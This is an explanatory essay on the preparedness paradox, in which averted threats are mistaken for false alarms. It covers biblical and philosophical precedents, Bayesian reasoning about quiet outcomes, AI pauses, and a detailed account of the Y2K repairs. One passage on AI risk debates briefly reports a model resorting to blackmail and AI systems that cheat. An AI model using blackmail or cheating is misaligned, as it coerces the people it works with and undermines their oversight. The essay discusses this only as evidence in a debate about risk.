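# The preparedness paradox: when averted threats are remembered as false alarms

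## What the preparedness paradox is

The preparedness paradox is the mistaken belief that a threat was exaggerated, when preparation prevented most of the harm. People act on a warning, see little damage afterwards and conclude that there was never much to fear. The problem can arise with any protection that works by stopping something from happening, such as a vaccine, a flood wall or a treaty.

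Germany in the spring of 2020 is a well-known case. Virologists warned that the new coronavirus could overwhelm hospitals, the authorities closed schools and shops, and the hospitals still had free beds. Christian Drosten, who ran the virology institute at Berlin's Charité hospital and advised the government, told The Guardian that many people now saw him as the man crippling the economy. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Germany’s leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the ‘prevention paradox’* (2020), the interview also covered why the "prevention paradox" kept him awake at night. By late May, the dispute around him included a Nazi image and a death threat, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. The lack of a hospital crisis does not explain all of this hostility. The editor of the tabloid Bild, for example, was attacking the methods of a particular study, a criticism scientists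 can face at any time.

An averted threat is a danger that would have caused serious harm if people had not acted to prevent it. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that would not have caused serious harm even if nobody had acted. The preparedness paradox consists in mistaking an averted threat for a false alarm, so anyone who applies the term to a case is claiming that the danger was real and has to show that it was.

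### Four outcomes, three of them quiet

Either the threat is real or it is not, and either people act or they do not. That gives four combinations.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | Averted threat: calm | Disaster |
| The threat is not real | False alarm with needless action: calm | False alarm, ignored: calm |

Three of the four cells end in a quiet outcome, meaning a period after a warning in which the predicted disaster does not occur, for whatever reason. Once people have acted, they see calm whether or not the threat was real. Had they done nothing, they would have found out if it was real, possibly by suffering terrible harm. The philosopher Boudry made this point early in the pandemic in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, and also worried that the virus might be a dry run for something worse.

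An averted threat differs from a needless precaution in its counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had taken the protective action. Nobody can observe this directly. The nearest substitute is usually a comparison group of places, firms or systems that took little or no protective action, because they show what the threat does when unopposed. Without such evidence, people can mistake an averted threat for a false alarm or credit a useless precaution with their safety, and someone selling a worthless remedy can cite the absence of harm as evidence that it worked.

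The table simplifies, since threats come in degrees, protection often works only in part, and sometimes luck prevents the harm. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, recalls that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". Dupuy wonders whether that is too hasty, since the repeated scares may have kept leaders from growing complacent. Both men were interpreting the same fact, that nuclear war did not happen. People have disagreed in much the same way about the repair of computers before the year 2000 and about the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

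### Jonah, Merton and Jonas

The difficulty is much older than its name. In the *Daily Readings* of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the prophet Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God drops the punishment. In the next chapter, in USCCB's *Jonah*, Jonah is furious. He says he first ran away from the mission because he knew God was merciful, and he asks to die. Then he waits outside the city to see what will happen to it.

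In the Bible, Jonah complains about God's mercy and never mentions his own reputation. Later Jewish commentators added the concern for his reputation. In Posen Library's *The Midrash on Jonah*, a translation of a retelling compiled no earlier than the eighth century, God had already sent Jonah to Jerusalem to proclaim its destruction. The Israelites repented, God spared them, and they called Jonah a false prophet. He flees the mission to Nineveh because he expects foreigners to call him the same. The Jerusalem episode fits the preparedness paradox better than the biblical story does, because the people who heeded the warning then denounced the man who gave it.

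Abarbanel, a fifteenth-century commentator, rejected the idea that the Ninevites would think Jonah a false prophet when their city was spared. According to the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *The Meaning of the Book of Jonah*, he objected that they had repented and so must have taken Jonah for a true prophet. This is a good objection, and it applies to other averted threats. People who went to great trouble over a warning presumably believed it, so something must change their minds if they later call it a false alarm. Perhaps they forget how the danger looked beforehand. Or perhaps the people who judge the warning are not the people who acted on it. For example, a minister orders shops to close, and a shopkeeper who never thought it necessary later decides whether it was worth the lost trade.

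Another commentator, Malbim, thought Jonah should have offered repentance as a way out instead of announcing unqualified doom. Dupuy draws the same distinction using Bison futé, the French service that forecasts holiday traffic. It announces the jams that will form if drivers keep to their plans, so the forecast is still correct when drivers change their plans and the roads stay clear. A prophet, in Dupuy's sense, announces the one future that is going to happen, so if he prevents it, he has made himself a false prophet. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015), Dupuy names this family of paradoxes after both the biblical Jonah and the German philosopher Hans Jonas.

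Conditional wording solves the logical problem but not the practical one. A listener who remembers "there will be a catastrophe" but forgets "unless we act" will judge a conditional warning as harshly as an unconditional one. Even a listener who remembers both parts needs some reason to think the catastrophe would have happened without action.

The sociologist Robert Merton brought the idea into social science in a 1936 article on the unintended consequences of action. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives his term as the "self-defeating prediction", meaning a public forecast that proves false because it changes the course of events. (Merton later coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the reverse.) Its example is the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped spur the agricultural research that then made starvation unlikely. The example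 may not fit, because farmers and plant breeders had other reasons to want higher yields. If they would have achieved them without the warnings, the forecast was wrong but not self-defeating.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, Jonas wrote that a prophecy of doom is made to prevent the doom. He concluded, in the English text that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, that "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" on the ground that things did not turn out so badly. Dupuy cites a longer version, which also suggests that the alarmists' blunder may be their merit.

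Jonas's rule for decisions is bound to produce some false alarms. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains the reasoning. Because modern technology puts so much at stake and we are poor at predicting its effects, Jonas concludes that we should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. The rule rests on an absolute prohibition on gambling with the existence of humanity. People who follow the rule will sometimes act to prevent disasters that were never coming. Jonas can answer that they were still right to act, given what anyone knew at the time, and for the largest dangers that is a strong answer. But it only defends the decision to warn and gives no reason to believe that a particular warning saved anyone, so a critic can fairly ask for that evidence.

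### How the name got its present meaning

"Preparedness paradox" began as a phrase about money. The record of a July 1949 congressional hearing on a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay contains a remark by General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, about a preparedness paradox facing military planners. Spending too much on readiness could bankrupt the country, and spending too little would leave the army unready. The business writers Day and Dennis use "the paradox of preparedness" to describe how leaders tend to do nothing about a credible warning of uncertain timing. The present sense of "preparedness paradox" differs from both because it concerns how people judge a danger after somebody has acted to avert it.

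The term's present sense spread with COVID-19. An article in the Canadian magazine Maclean's argued that the better people did at flattening the curve of infections, the more they would question whether they had needed to try so hard. It quoted Emilie Mazzacurati, the head of a climate-risk firm, as saying that when you do things right, "you're never proven right because you've prevented bad things from happening". The concern was that successful sacrifices against the virus would make it harder to ask people for sacrifices for climate policy.

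*The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, goes further than the definition above. It proposes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give him afterwards. For example, the captain of the Titanic is blamed for hitting the iceberg, but would have received little praise for steering round it. The post supports the claim with examples and an argument about political incentives, but finding out whether people behave this way would require measurement.

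### Rose's prevention paradox and risk compensation

Drosten's phrase, "prevention paradox", already referred to a pattern that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Rose's example is Down syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, but where most women have children young, younger mothers bear most of the affected children. If a million births to younger mothers each carry a risk of one in a thousand, and fifty thousand births to older mothers each carry a risk of one in a hundred, the younger group has 1,000 cases and the older group 500, even though each older mother's risk is ten times higher.

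Rose's finding concerns whom a health programme should reach. It does not depend on a mistaken belief, because it would hold even if everyone understood what the programme had achieved. The two ideas overlap when a measure spreads a large benefit so thinly over a whole population that each person has little to notice. People who notice no benefit may well come to doubt the measure.

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. The usual example is a town behind a levee, an embankment that holds a river back. Residents come to think of their land as free from floods and build houses on the floodplain, where a flood that overtops the levee will do far more damage than floods did before. They overestimate their protection, whereas people subject to the preparedness paradox underestimate it because they think nothing would have happened without it. One town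 can have both kinds of people. Those building on the floodplain need to hear about the levee's limits, while those who want to stop paying for the levee need to hear about the floods it has held back.

### From a quiet outcome to a lost protection

The worry is that a mistaken belief about the past, harmless by itself, could lead people to abandon protection they still need. This would happen in four steps: little harm follows a warning, people lower their estimate of the threat, they lose trust in those who warned of it, and they stop supporting the protection, which lapses while the danger remains. Marginal Revolution describes most of this sequence: a measure seems to have been unnecessary, trust falls, and it becomes harder to act in the next emergency.

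The sequence can stop at any step. People may decide that a danger was smaller than they had feared and still think the warning was reasonable, just as homeowners whose houses have not burned down do not usually feel cheated by their insurers. They may stop listening to the person who warned them but keep the protection, because it is cheap or because a law requires it and nobody bothers to repeal the law. Where trust does fall, the result may be a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones were followed by nothing. Unlike the boy in the fable, the person who loses trust under the preparedness paradox was telling the truth.

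Support for protections can also fall for reasons unrelated to the paradox, such as their cost, a shift in attention, or a change of government. The blog post cites the UK COVID Inquiry's finding that British pandemic planning had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease and neglected to prevent its spread. It connects this with politicians being rewarded more for handling emergencies than for avoiding them. That reading is plausible, but planners may simply have believed that a fast-moving virus could not be stopped, which doesn't require anyone to have misjudged an earlier success. Attributing a lapsed protection to the paradox therefore requires evidence that people made that misjudgment, as well as evidence of the lapse.

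### What an AI pause can mean

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing more capable AI, by one company, one country or many countries. In the smallest version, one company puts off training its next model while its competitors carry on. A company may also finish a model and not release it, but this is a pause only in a loose sense, because the staff may go on using the model and building its successor. A national halt legally binds every developer within a country's borders. An international halt requires many governments to agree to stop together, and each will want a way to check that the others have stopped.

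These measures differ in how much anyone could learn from a quiet outcome. When one company waits, its competitors form a rough comparison group. If they build more capable systems and nothing terrible follows, that counts to some degree against the warning. A national halt still allows comparison with laboratories in other countries, but an international halt that everyone complies with leaves no comparison group.

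If no worldwide catastrophe occurred, supporters of a worldwide halt could claim more credit than supporters of one company's short delay. The company's delay could hardly have prevented a catastrophe by itself while every competitor kept training. A worldwide halt could have prevented one, but its supporters would also have the most difficulty proving that it did.

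## What a quiet outcome shows about the threat

Calm after a warning counts to some degree against the warning. How much it counts depends on what people did in the meantime, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after an observation, gives the amount. Let T stand for "the threat is real" and Q for "the outcome is quiet", and read the upright bar as "given":

P(T | Q) = P(Q | T) × P(T) / P(Q)

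After a quiet outcome, the probability that the threat was real is the probability the observer gave it beforehand, multiplied by the probability of calm if the threat is real and divided by the overall probability of calm. That overall probability includes both real threats that stayed quiet and false alarms. As Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, an observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

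### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks a threat has a 50% chance of being real. Without protection, a real threat would cause disaster 90% of the time. Protection prevents 90% of those disasters, and a false alarm never causes one.

Of 1,000 warnings like this one, 500 would concern real threats, which would cause 450 disasters if nobody acted. Protection would prevent 405 of those disasters and the other 45 would happen, so 455 of the real threats would end quietly. All 500 false alarms would end quietly too. Of the 955 quiet outcomes, 455, or about 48%, would involve a real threat. After a quiet outcome, the observer's belief that the threat was real should therefore fall from 50% to about 48%.

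An observer who ignores the protection expects only 50 of the 500 real threats to pass quietly. To that observer, 50 of 550 quiet outcomes involve a real threat, so their belief that the threat was real falls to about 9%. Someone who thinks the protection stopped only 20% of disasters ends up in between, at about 22%.

| Share of disasters the observer thinks protection stopped | Chance of calm if the threat is real | Belief after a quiet outcome (50% before) |
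|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 90% | 91% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In every row but the last, belief in the threat should fall at least a little after a quiet outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains why in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. If seeing a disaster would raise belief in the threat, then not seeing one has to lower it. In the example, a disaster would have raised belief to 100%, but with good protection there was only a 4.5% chance of one. The small fall in belief after a quiet outcome exactly balances that small chance of a large rise.

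Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking this rule is Earl Warren, later governor of California. In February 1942 Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting to launch a coordinated attack. Yudkowsky objects that a lack of sabotage is even more likely if there is no plot. Some commenters defended Warren, arguing that if officials had expected scattered sabotage, calm would be evidence for a disciplined organisation over scattered saboteurs. They are right, and calm could even make a disciplined plot more probable than before, but it would still lower the probability that there were saboteurs of any kind. People who warn of a danger can therefore argue that calm proves little, but not that it supports their warning.

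How far belief in the threat should fall after a quiet outcome depends on how effective the protection was. If the threat was real, the observer at 9% has fallen into the preparedness paradox. The observer at 22% may have reasoned well from a low opinion of the protection, and that opinion can be correct. Someone who saw that the precautions were late and patchy, and that nothing happened anyway, has good reason to doubt the threat.

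Usually nobody knows how effective the protection was, so a quiet outcome is evidence about both the threat and the protection. Suppose an observer thinks the protection is equally likely to stop 90% of disasters or only 20%. After a quiet outcome, the observer's belief in the threat should fall from 50% to about 37%. The observer should also conclude that, if the threat was real, there is about a 76% chance that the protection was the more effective kind. A quiet outcome is therefore some evidence that there was no danger and some evidence that the precautions were excellent, and people can cite whichever conclusion they prefer.

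The starting figure matters as well. A person who began at 90% and trusts the protection ends at 89%, while a person who began at 5% ends just below 5%. A quiet outcome after good protection barely changes either estimate, so it cannot settle their disagreement. There may be no good way to choose the starting figure. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that skilled forecasters earn trust through short-range predictions about events with many precedents. No such record exists for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, so nobody can check whether a person who says 50% is any better at estimating it than a person who says 5%.

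Whether acting was sensible depends on what people knew at the time, as with Jonas's rule, and not on this arithmetic. The blog post *Averting Disaster* compares precautions to the onside kick, a risky play in American football that works about 60% of the time when the other side does not expect it. Commentators praised a coach whose onside kick worked in the 2010 Super Bowl. They would probably have blamed him had it failed, even though the bet would have been the same.

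### Threats without a date

Y2K was a fault that could make computers storing years as two digits misread 2000 as 1900, so people knew roughly when to look for the damage. Most dangers have no known date. If there is no pandemic this year, there may still be one next year.

Suppose a threat, if real, has a 5% chance of striking in any one year. A quiet year then has a probability of 95% if the threat is real and 100% if it is not, so it is only weak evidence against the threat. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the threat is real should still be about 49% confident after one quiet year without protection. Their confidence should fall to about 37% after ten such years, 26% after twenty and 10% after 43. If protection stops nine in ten strikes, ten quiet years should lower confidence about as much as one unprotected quiet year.

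A calm year or two does not refute a warning about an undated threat, even if the protection had no effect. A long run of calm years does count against the warning, though. Someone who lowers the estimated yearly risk with each new decade, from 5% to 2% and then to 1%, is abandoning the original warning.

Doctors have a rule of thumb for how much risk a clean record leaves open. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above about 30, its probability per case could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule for surgeons who had begun to report series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule uses the risk that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For a small risk p, the chance of n clean cases is roughly e^(−np),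 which is 5% when np is about 3. A surgeon with 100 clean operations may therefore still have a complication rate as high as 3%.

Under the rule, 60 quiet years do not quite exclude a risk of 5% a year, and it would take 300 to lower the limit to 1%. The rule assumes that each year resembles the last, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps changing. If protection was in place throughout, the limit applies to the risk with protection, and the risk without it could be far higher.

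The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not happened yet, warns that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. It recommends instead putting everything known about the danger into the starting probability and working with the full range of uncertainty that results.

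### Threats that would leave no observers

People can never find in their own past an event that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to look. Their record contains no such event whether these events are common or rare. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named after this range of events that nobody can find in their own past.

In Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would live through one on 50 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, although half of all the planets had one. The survivors' records would therefore understate the danger by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as the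 chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records give no ground for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom had already made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and looked for a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that this bias would not affect.

Thomas accepts that survivors will always find no life-ending disaster in their past, but he denies that this misleads them. He imagines an observer on Mars, who is in no danger, watching Earth for very many generations. She sees that no eruption has ended life there and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. A person on Earth at that time knows the same facts about Earth's history. Only the Martian could have seen a dead planet, but Thomas thinks people should go by the evidence they have, and the two have the same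 evidence.

On this account, the factor of 5.5 applies to how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. If they have to infer the rate from the record, they must also count life's long survival as evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. He grants that one step is open to dispute, which is whether people should reason about chances in the ordinary way when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Still, the Martian example is hard to rebut, and a very long record probably does show that natural catastrophes of this kind are rare.

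Humanity has no past record for a danger that a new technology creates, so a few calm years show little about whether the danger is real. Persuading people is even harder when the threat is to everyone. A disaster somewhere may eventually prove a warning about an ordinary threat right, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to see the proof. Living people can only ever see that the disaster hasn't happened, so experience can only weaken their belief in the warning, and any support for it has to come from elsewhere.

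Some evidence about the asteroid threat does not depend on Earth's having escaped disaster. Astronomers can search directly for objects whose paths cross Earth's. They can also study craters on the Moon, which preserves them far better than Earth does and whose record does not depend on anyone having survived there. Ćirković and colleagues note that both sources have limits. Surveys might miss a population of large, dark objects. Scientists cannot yet date many lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones date from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

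### Evidence about what would have happened

When protection is good, the protected place gives little evidence about whether the threat was real, so it is better to look at comparable places without protection. In the worked example, calm under protection left belief in the threat at 48%. If a second place had no protection, faced the same threat independently and also stayed calm, that belief should fall to about 8%. If the second place suffered a disaster instead, the threat was real. This is why critics of the Y2K repairs often cite countries that did little about the fault.

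A comparison group misleads when it differs from the protected group in some way besides protection. Places that take few precautions may do so because they have little to lose. They may also benefit from other people's precautions, as an unvaccinated child does in a town where nearly everyone else is vaccinated. In both cases, the lack of harm makes a real threat look like a false alarm. When the places that neglect a precaution are poor or badly run, they would have fared worse anyway, so the comparison overstates what the precaution achieved.

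Often every place prepared for the threat, but some prepared more than others. If the places that prepared less suffered more harm, that suggests the threat was real and the protection helped. But people do not distribute protection at random. Towns on the most dangerous stretch of a river tend to build the highest levees and may still flood more often than upstream towns with no levee, so a careless comparison would make it look as if levees cause floods.

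Tests before the event come closest to showing directly what would have happened without preparation. Engineers can expose an unprotected copy of a system to the conditions they fear and see if it breaks. A failure proves that the fault exists, but it may reveal little about the harm, since staff might have noticed the fault within the hour and worked round it. Tests can also be falsely reassuring, because a machine that passes alone may fail when it depends on a hundred others.

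Early small failures are evidence from uncontrolled, real-world conditions. They include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or protection. A run of small failures suggests that something larger was possible, but it may instead suggest that the system copes well, since each failure stayed small. People also report more faults when they have been told to look for them, so a rise in reports after a warning may not mean a rise in failures. A lack of small failures is reassuring only if the threat would have produced some. Yudkowsky makes the same point about fossils, which form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never lived.

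When a threat follows known physical laws, scientists can calculate what would have happened without action, as they have for a world that kept using the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This is especially valuable when the whole world acted together, because the calculation doesn't need an unprotected group for comparison. It can be wrong if the model leaves out an important process, so scientists need to check its forecasts against measurements. They also can't use physics to predict what people would have done. If people would have acted ten years later anyway, once the damage began to show, a model in which nobody ever acts will exaggerate the benefit of acting early.

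These kinds of evidence are most convincing together because they have different weaknesses. A badly run country may fare worse because it is poor, but poverty cannot explain why an unrepaired machine failed on a test bench.

### The tiger-repellent objection

A sceptic may suspect that the preparedness paradox excuses any failed prediction, because whoever made it can say that the warning prevented the outcome. A 1996 episode of *The Simpsons* has a well-known version of an old joke about this. In the scene, quoted on TV Tropes, Homer sees no bears in town and credits the new Bear Patrol. His daughter Lisa answers that by his logic she could claim that a rock keeps tigers away.

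People have offered this excuse in earnest. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) retells the story of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had shown mercy. According to Kelly's archival research, psychologists had joined the group in disguise, and one of them, whom the members revered, had mocked her first explanation. She wrote the message about light after he returned to the house professing renewed faith. The psychologists later reported that the believers kept their beliefs, but Kelly finds that Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved, so the excuse did not convince even the people most inclined to accept it for long.

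Bayes' rule shows why this excuse should not persuade anyone else. Its best case is the last row of the table, where the protection was perfect and a quiet outcome leaves belief in the threat unchanged. Somebody who gave Martin's flood one chance in a million beforehand, and who grants for the sake of argument that light stops floods, should still think there was one chance in a million that the flood was coming. Invoking the preparedness paradox therefore adds no reason to believe a warning.

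*Averting Disaster* observes that the pitch for a rock sold as tiger repellent, "See how well it works?", is also true of vaccination programmes. In both cases, the absence of harm alone doesn't show that the measure works. The vaccine differs from the rock because people without the vaccine catch the disease, while towns without the rock have no tigers either.

People who issue warnings can avoid the charge that they would treat any outcome as proof by saying in advance what would count against them. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how courts tried accused witches. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be good. Anyone who saw a single trial would hear only half of this reasoning, and Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down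 their predictions before an experiment. Someone warning of a computer fault could say beforehand that the warning was wrong if the firms that repair nothing come through unharmed.

A useful statement of this kind also includes an estimate of how well the precautions are likely to work. Some people warn that the precautions are too little and too late, and then, when nothing happens, say that the precautions succeeded. If the precautions were as weak as they had warned, few disasters would have been stopped, so their belief in the threat should drop to something like the 22% in the example. They may have since learned that the precautions were better than they thought, but they need to show how they learned it.

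Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that some warnings about AI are unfalsifiable. They criticise Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They say the book offers no predictions about weaker AI systems that could be tested before a hostile superintelligence exists. They also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online appendix that companies train chatbots to act friendly, so friendliness reveals little about the systems' goals. Yet they also cite bad behaviour, such as a model resorting to blackmail, as support for their theory.

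That combination can be consistent, though it may look like Spee's witch trial. Suppose that an AI system behaves well in 99% of situations if it is dangerous and 99.9% if it is safe. Good behaviour then lowers the odds that it is dangerous by less than 1%, while one bad incident multiplies them by ten. The weak point is the source of these figures, because people who choose them after the incident can make it prove whatever they like. Barnett and colleagues also think the incidents fit a rival theory better. They argue that humans blackmail and cheat, so one would expect the same from systems that learned human motives rather than alien ones. An incident that both theories predict equally well gives no reason to prefer either, however alarming it is.

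## Y2K repairs and the dispute over what they prevented

Organisations around the world spent several years and hundreds of billions of dollars preparing their computers for 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. Many of the engineers who did the work believe they prevented serious harm, while critics call Y2K a panic about nothing and believe most of the money was wasted. Which view is right depends on the kind of computer system.

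### Two missing digits

In the 1960s programmers often kept data on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer storage was expensive. They saved space by leaving the century out of dates, so 1965 became 65. The software engineer Martyn Thomas explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they did not think their programs would still be running when this became a problem.

Programs that stored years as two digits could go wrong when they handled dates on both sides of 2000. In 1999 a program could find the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Depending on how the programmer had written the next step, it might stop, reject the record or carry on with a wrong age. Sorting by year also went wrong, because 00 comes before 99 and the newest records were placed before the oldest. In the late 1980s a British shop reportedly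 turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read a use-by date in 2000 as 1900.

Some of these faults would appear well before midnight on 31 December 1999. In *The Millennium Bug*, Ross Anderson (1999) describes a British bank where he worked in 1986, which was installing accounting software that used two-digit years. His manager saw that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and eventually ordinary current accounts. The bank's leaders refused to change their plans, the manager resigned, and the bank later spent a large sum on repairs.

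Dates also mattered in embedded systems, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts, alarms and production lines. Some of these systems tracked the date, and the equipment's owners often did not know which ones did.

One of the two main ways engineers repaired software was to give every year four digits. This fix was unambiguous and permanent, but programs pass dates to one another, so engineers had to change programs, files and databases together, sometimes across a whole chain of companies.

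The cheaper repair, windowing, keeps two-digit years and adds a rule for inferring the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. To find the time between 98 and 05, it would subtract 1998 from 2005 and correctly get seven years. But programmers could easily overlook a place that needed the rule, and the repair eventually fails. In 2020, this program would read the year as 1920. Connected systems also need the same cutoff, or one may read 25 as 2025 while another reads it as 1925.

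Some organisations replaced their systems. Others just set their clocks back, which postponed the fault without removing it. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes setting clocks back as the most common fix outside the United States.

### What the work cost

Thomas puts the worldwide cost at US$300–500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor. The Senate committee traced a $500 billion estimate to a Newsweek journalist. The research firm IDC estimated $320 billion, including $134 billion in the United States. For the United States alone, the Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion, and Gartner, another research firm, estimated $150–225 billion.

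The official estimate of Australia's Y2K spending was A$12 billion. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) suspects that this is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most organisations but spent only A$544 million on its own programme.

The Y2K spending totals include some purchases that firms would have made anyway. A company that replaced an ageing computer in 1998 instead of 2001 might count the whole price as Y2K spending, although it had only bought the machine three years early. Many companies also gained their first full inventory of their systems. The cost of protection against Y2K was therefore lower than the totals, but nobody knows by how much.

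### The case that the repairs averted a disaster

Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic control service. He had a professional stake in the work, and he saw far more of what it uncovered than most people did.

Much of his evidence comes from engineers who set clocks forward to see what would break. In mid-1997 Chrysler closed its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. The next year a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on a reactor's computers, expecting nothing unusual, but the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

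The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its production lines. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Even three mattered, because a company that cannot tell whether food has cooked properly has to destroy it.

On their own, these failures might have done little harm. Chrysler's staff could presumably have forced a door, and shutting down is usually the safe response for a reactor. Thomas's main worry was that the same fault could strike many systems at once. A supplier can send an engineer when one factory's controller breaks, but not when thousands of customers need one on the same morning.

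The repairs missed some faults. Just before the new year, card machines in British shops began rejecting valid credit cards because they checked dates four working days ahead and could not recognise the year 2000. Retailers claimed they lost $5 million in sales.

A worse failure affected Down's syndrome screening at nine hospitals that used a laboratory system called PathLAN. The system had worked perfectly for ten years, but from January 2000 it calculated pregnant women's dates of birth incorrectly. The risk estimate depends partly on the mother's age, so more than 150 women received wrong results. Some who belonged in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome.

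This case shows a serious problem with fix on failure, the policy of leaving a system alone until it breaks. The policy only works if somebody notices the failure. People notice when a machine stops, but PathLAN kept producing believable results, and no later repair could help women who had already made decisions based on them.

Other items on Thomas's list are weaker evidence. He repeats a report that 15 nuclear reactors shut down, but the original news story has disappeared. The Senate committee lists minor glitches at seven nuclear plants, none in safety systems. Some failures came from the repairs themselves, so they do not show what would have happened without repairs. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and a Y2K software update filled the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors.

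Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" made many managers aware of the fault, argues in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that companies would not have spent billions because of one scary essay. He says they tested their systems hoping to prove him wrong and found that he was right. This is reasonable evidence that large firms found real faults, but the firms also had other reasons to spend. By 1997, most auditors were telling clients they would need Y2K certification to get their accounts approved. Some suppliers exploited this by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

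### The case that most of the work was unnecessary

Quiggin had already argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, and he would have repaired in advance the few critical systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. For nearly everything else, he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it fails.

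Italy is his main comparison. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British Y2K organisation advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened in Italy.

The calm abroad is awkward for the people who gave the warnings, because they had predicted where the trouble would be. The Senate committee called the low level of disruption overseas "somewhat surprising". In December, Nextgov (1999) reported that members of Congress had singled out China, Russia and Italy as likely to suffer most. It also quoted a US official who conceded that many countries had spent much less and had few problems, but said it would still have been irresponsible for the US government not to act.

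Small firms were a second unprepared group. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had worried about them but later received few reports of failures. It explained that firms rarely report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public heard about almost none of these. Quiggin replies that the council was describing a successful policy of "fix on failure".

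The 70% figure supports part of each side's case: the fault was common, so Y2K was a real problem, but staff could usually deal with it before customers noticed. Some later failures also stayed hidden. An anonymous finance worker quoted in Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* described a run of minor failures at banks and investment firms and said there was almost no chance that any would be publicly reported, partly because firms feared lawsuits. Hidden failures make the outcome look quieter than it was, but they can't have been very disruptive, or customers would have found out.

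Quiggin also thinks that people should have expected few problems in 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, as accounting systems entered the 2000 financial year and other software began to handle later dates. That meant there should be about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, which implied that none would fail in 2000 either.

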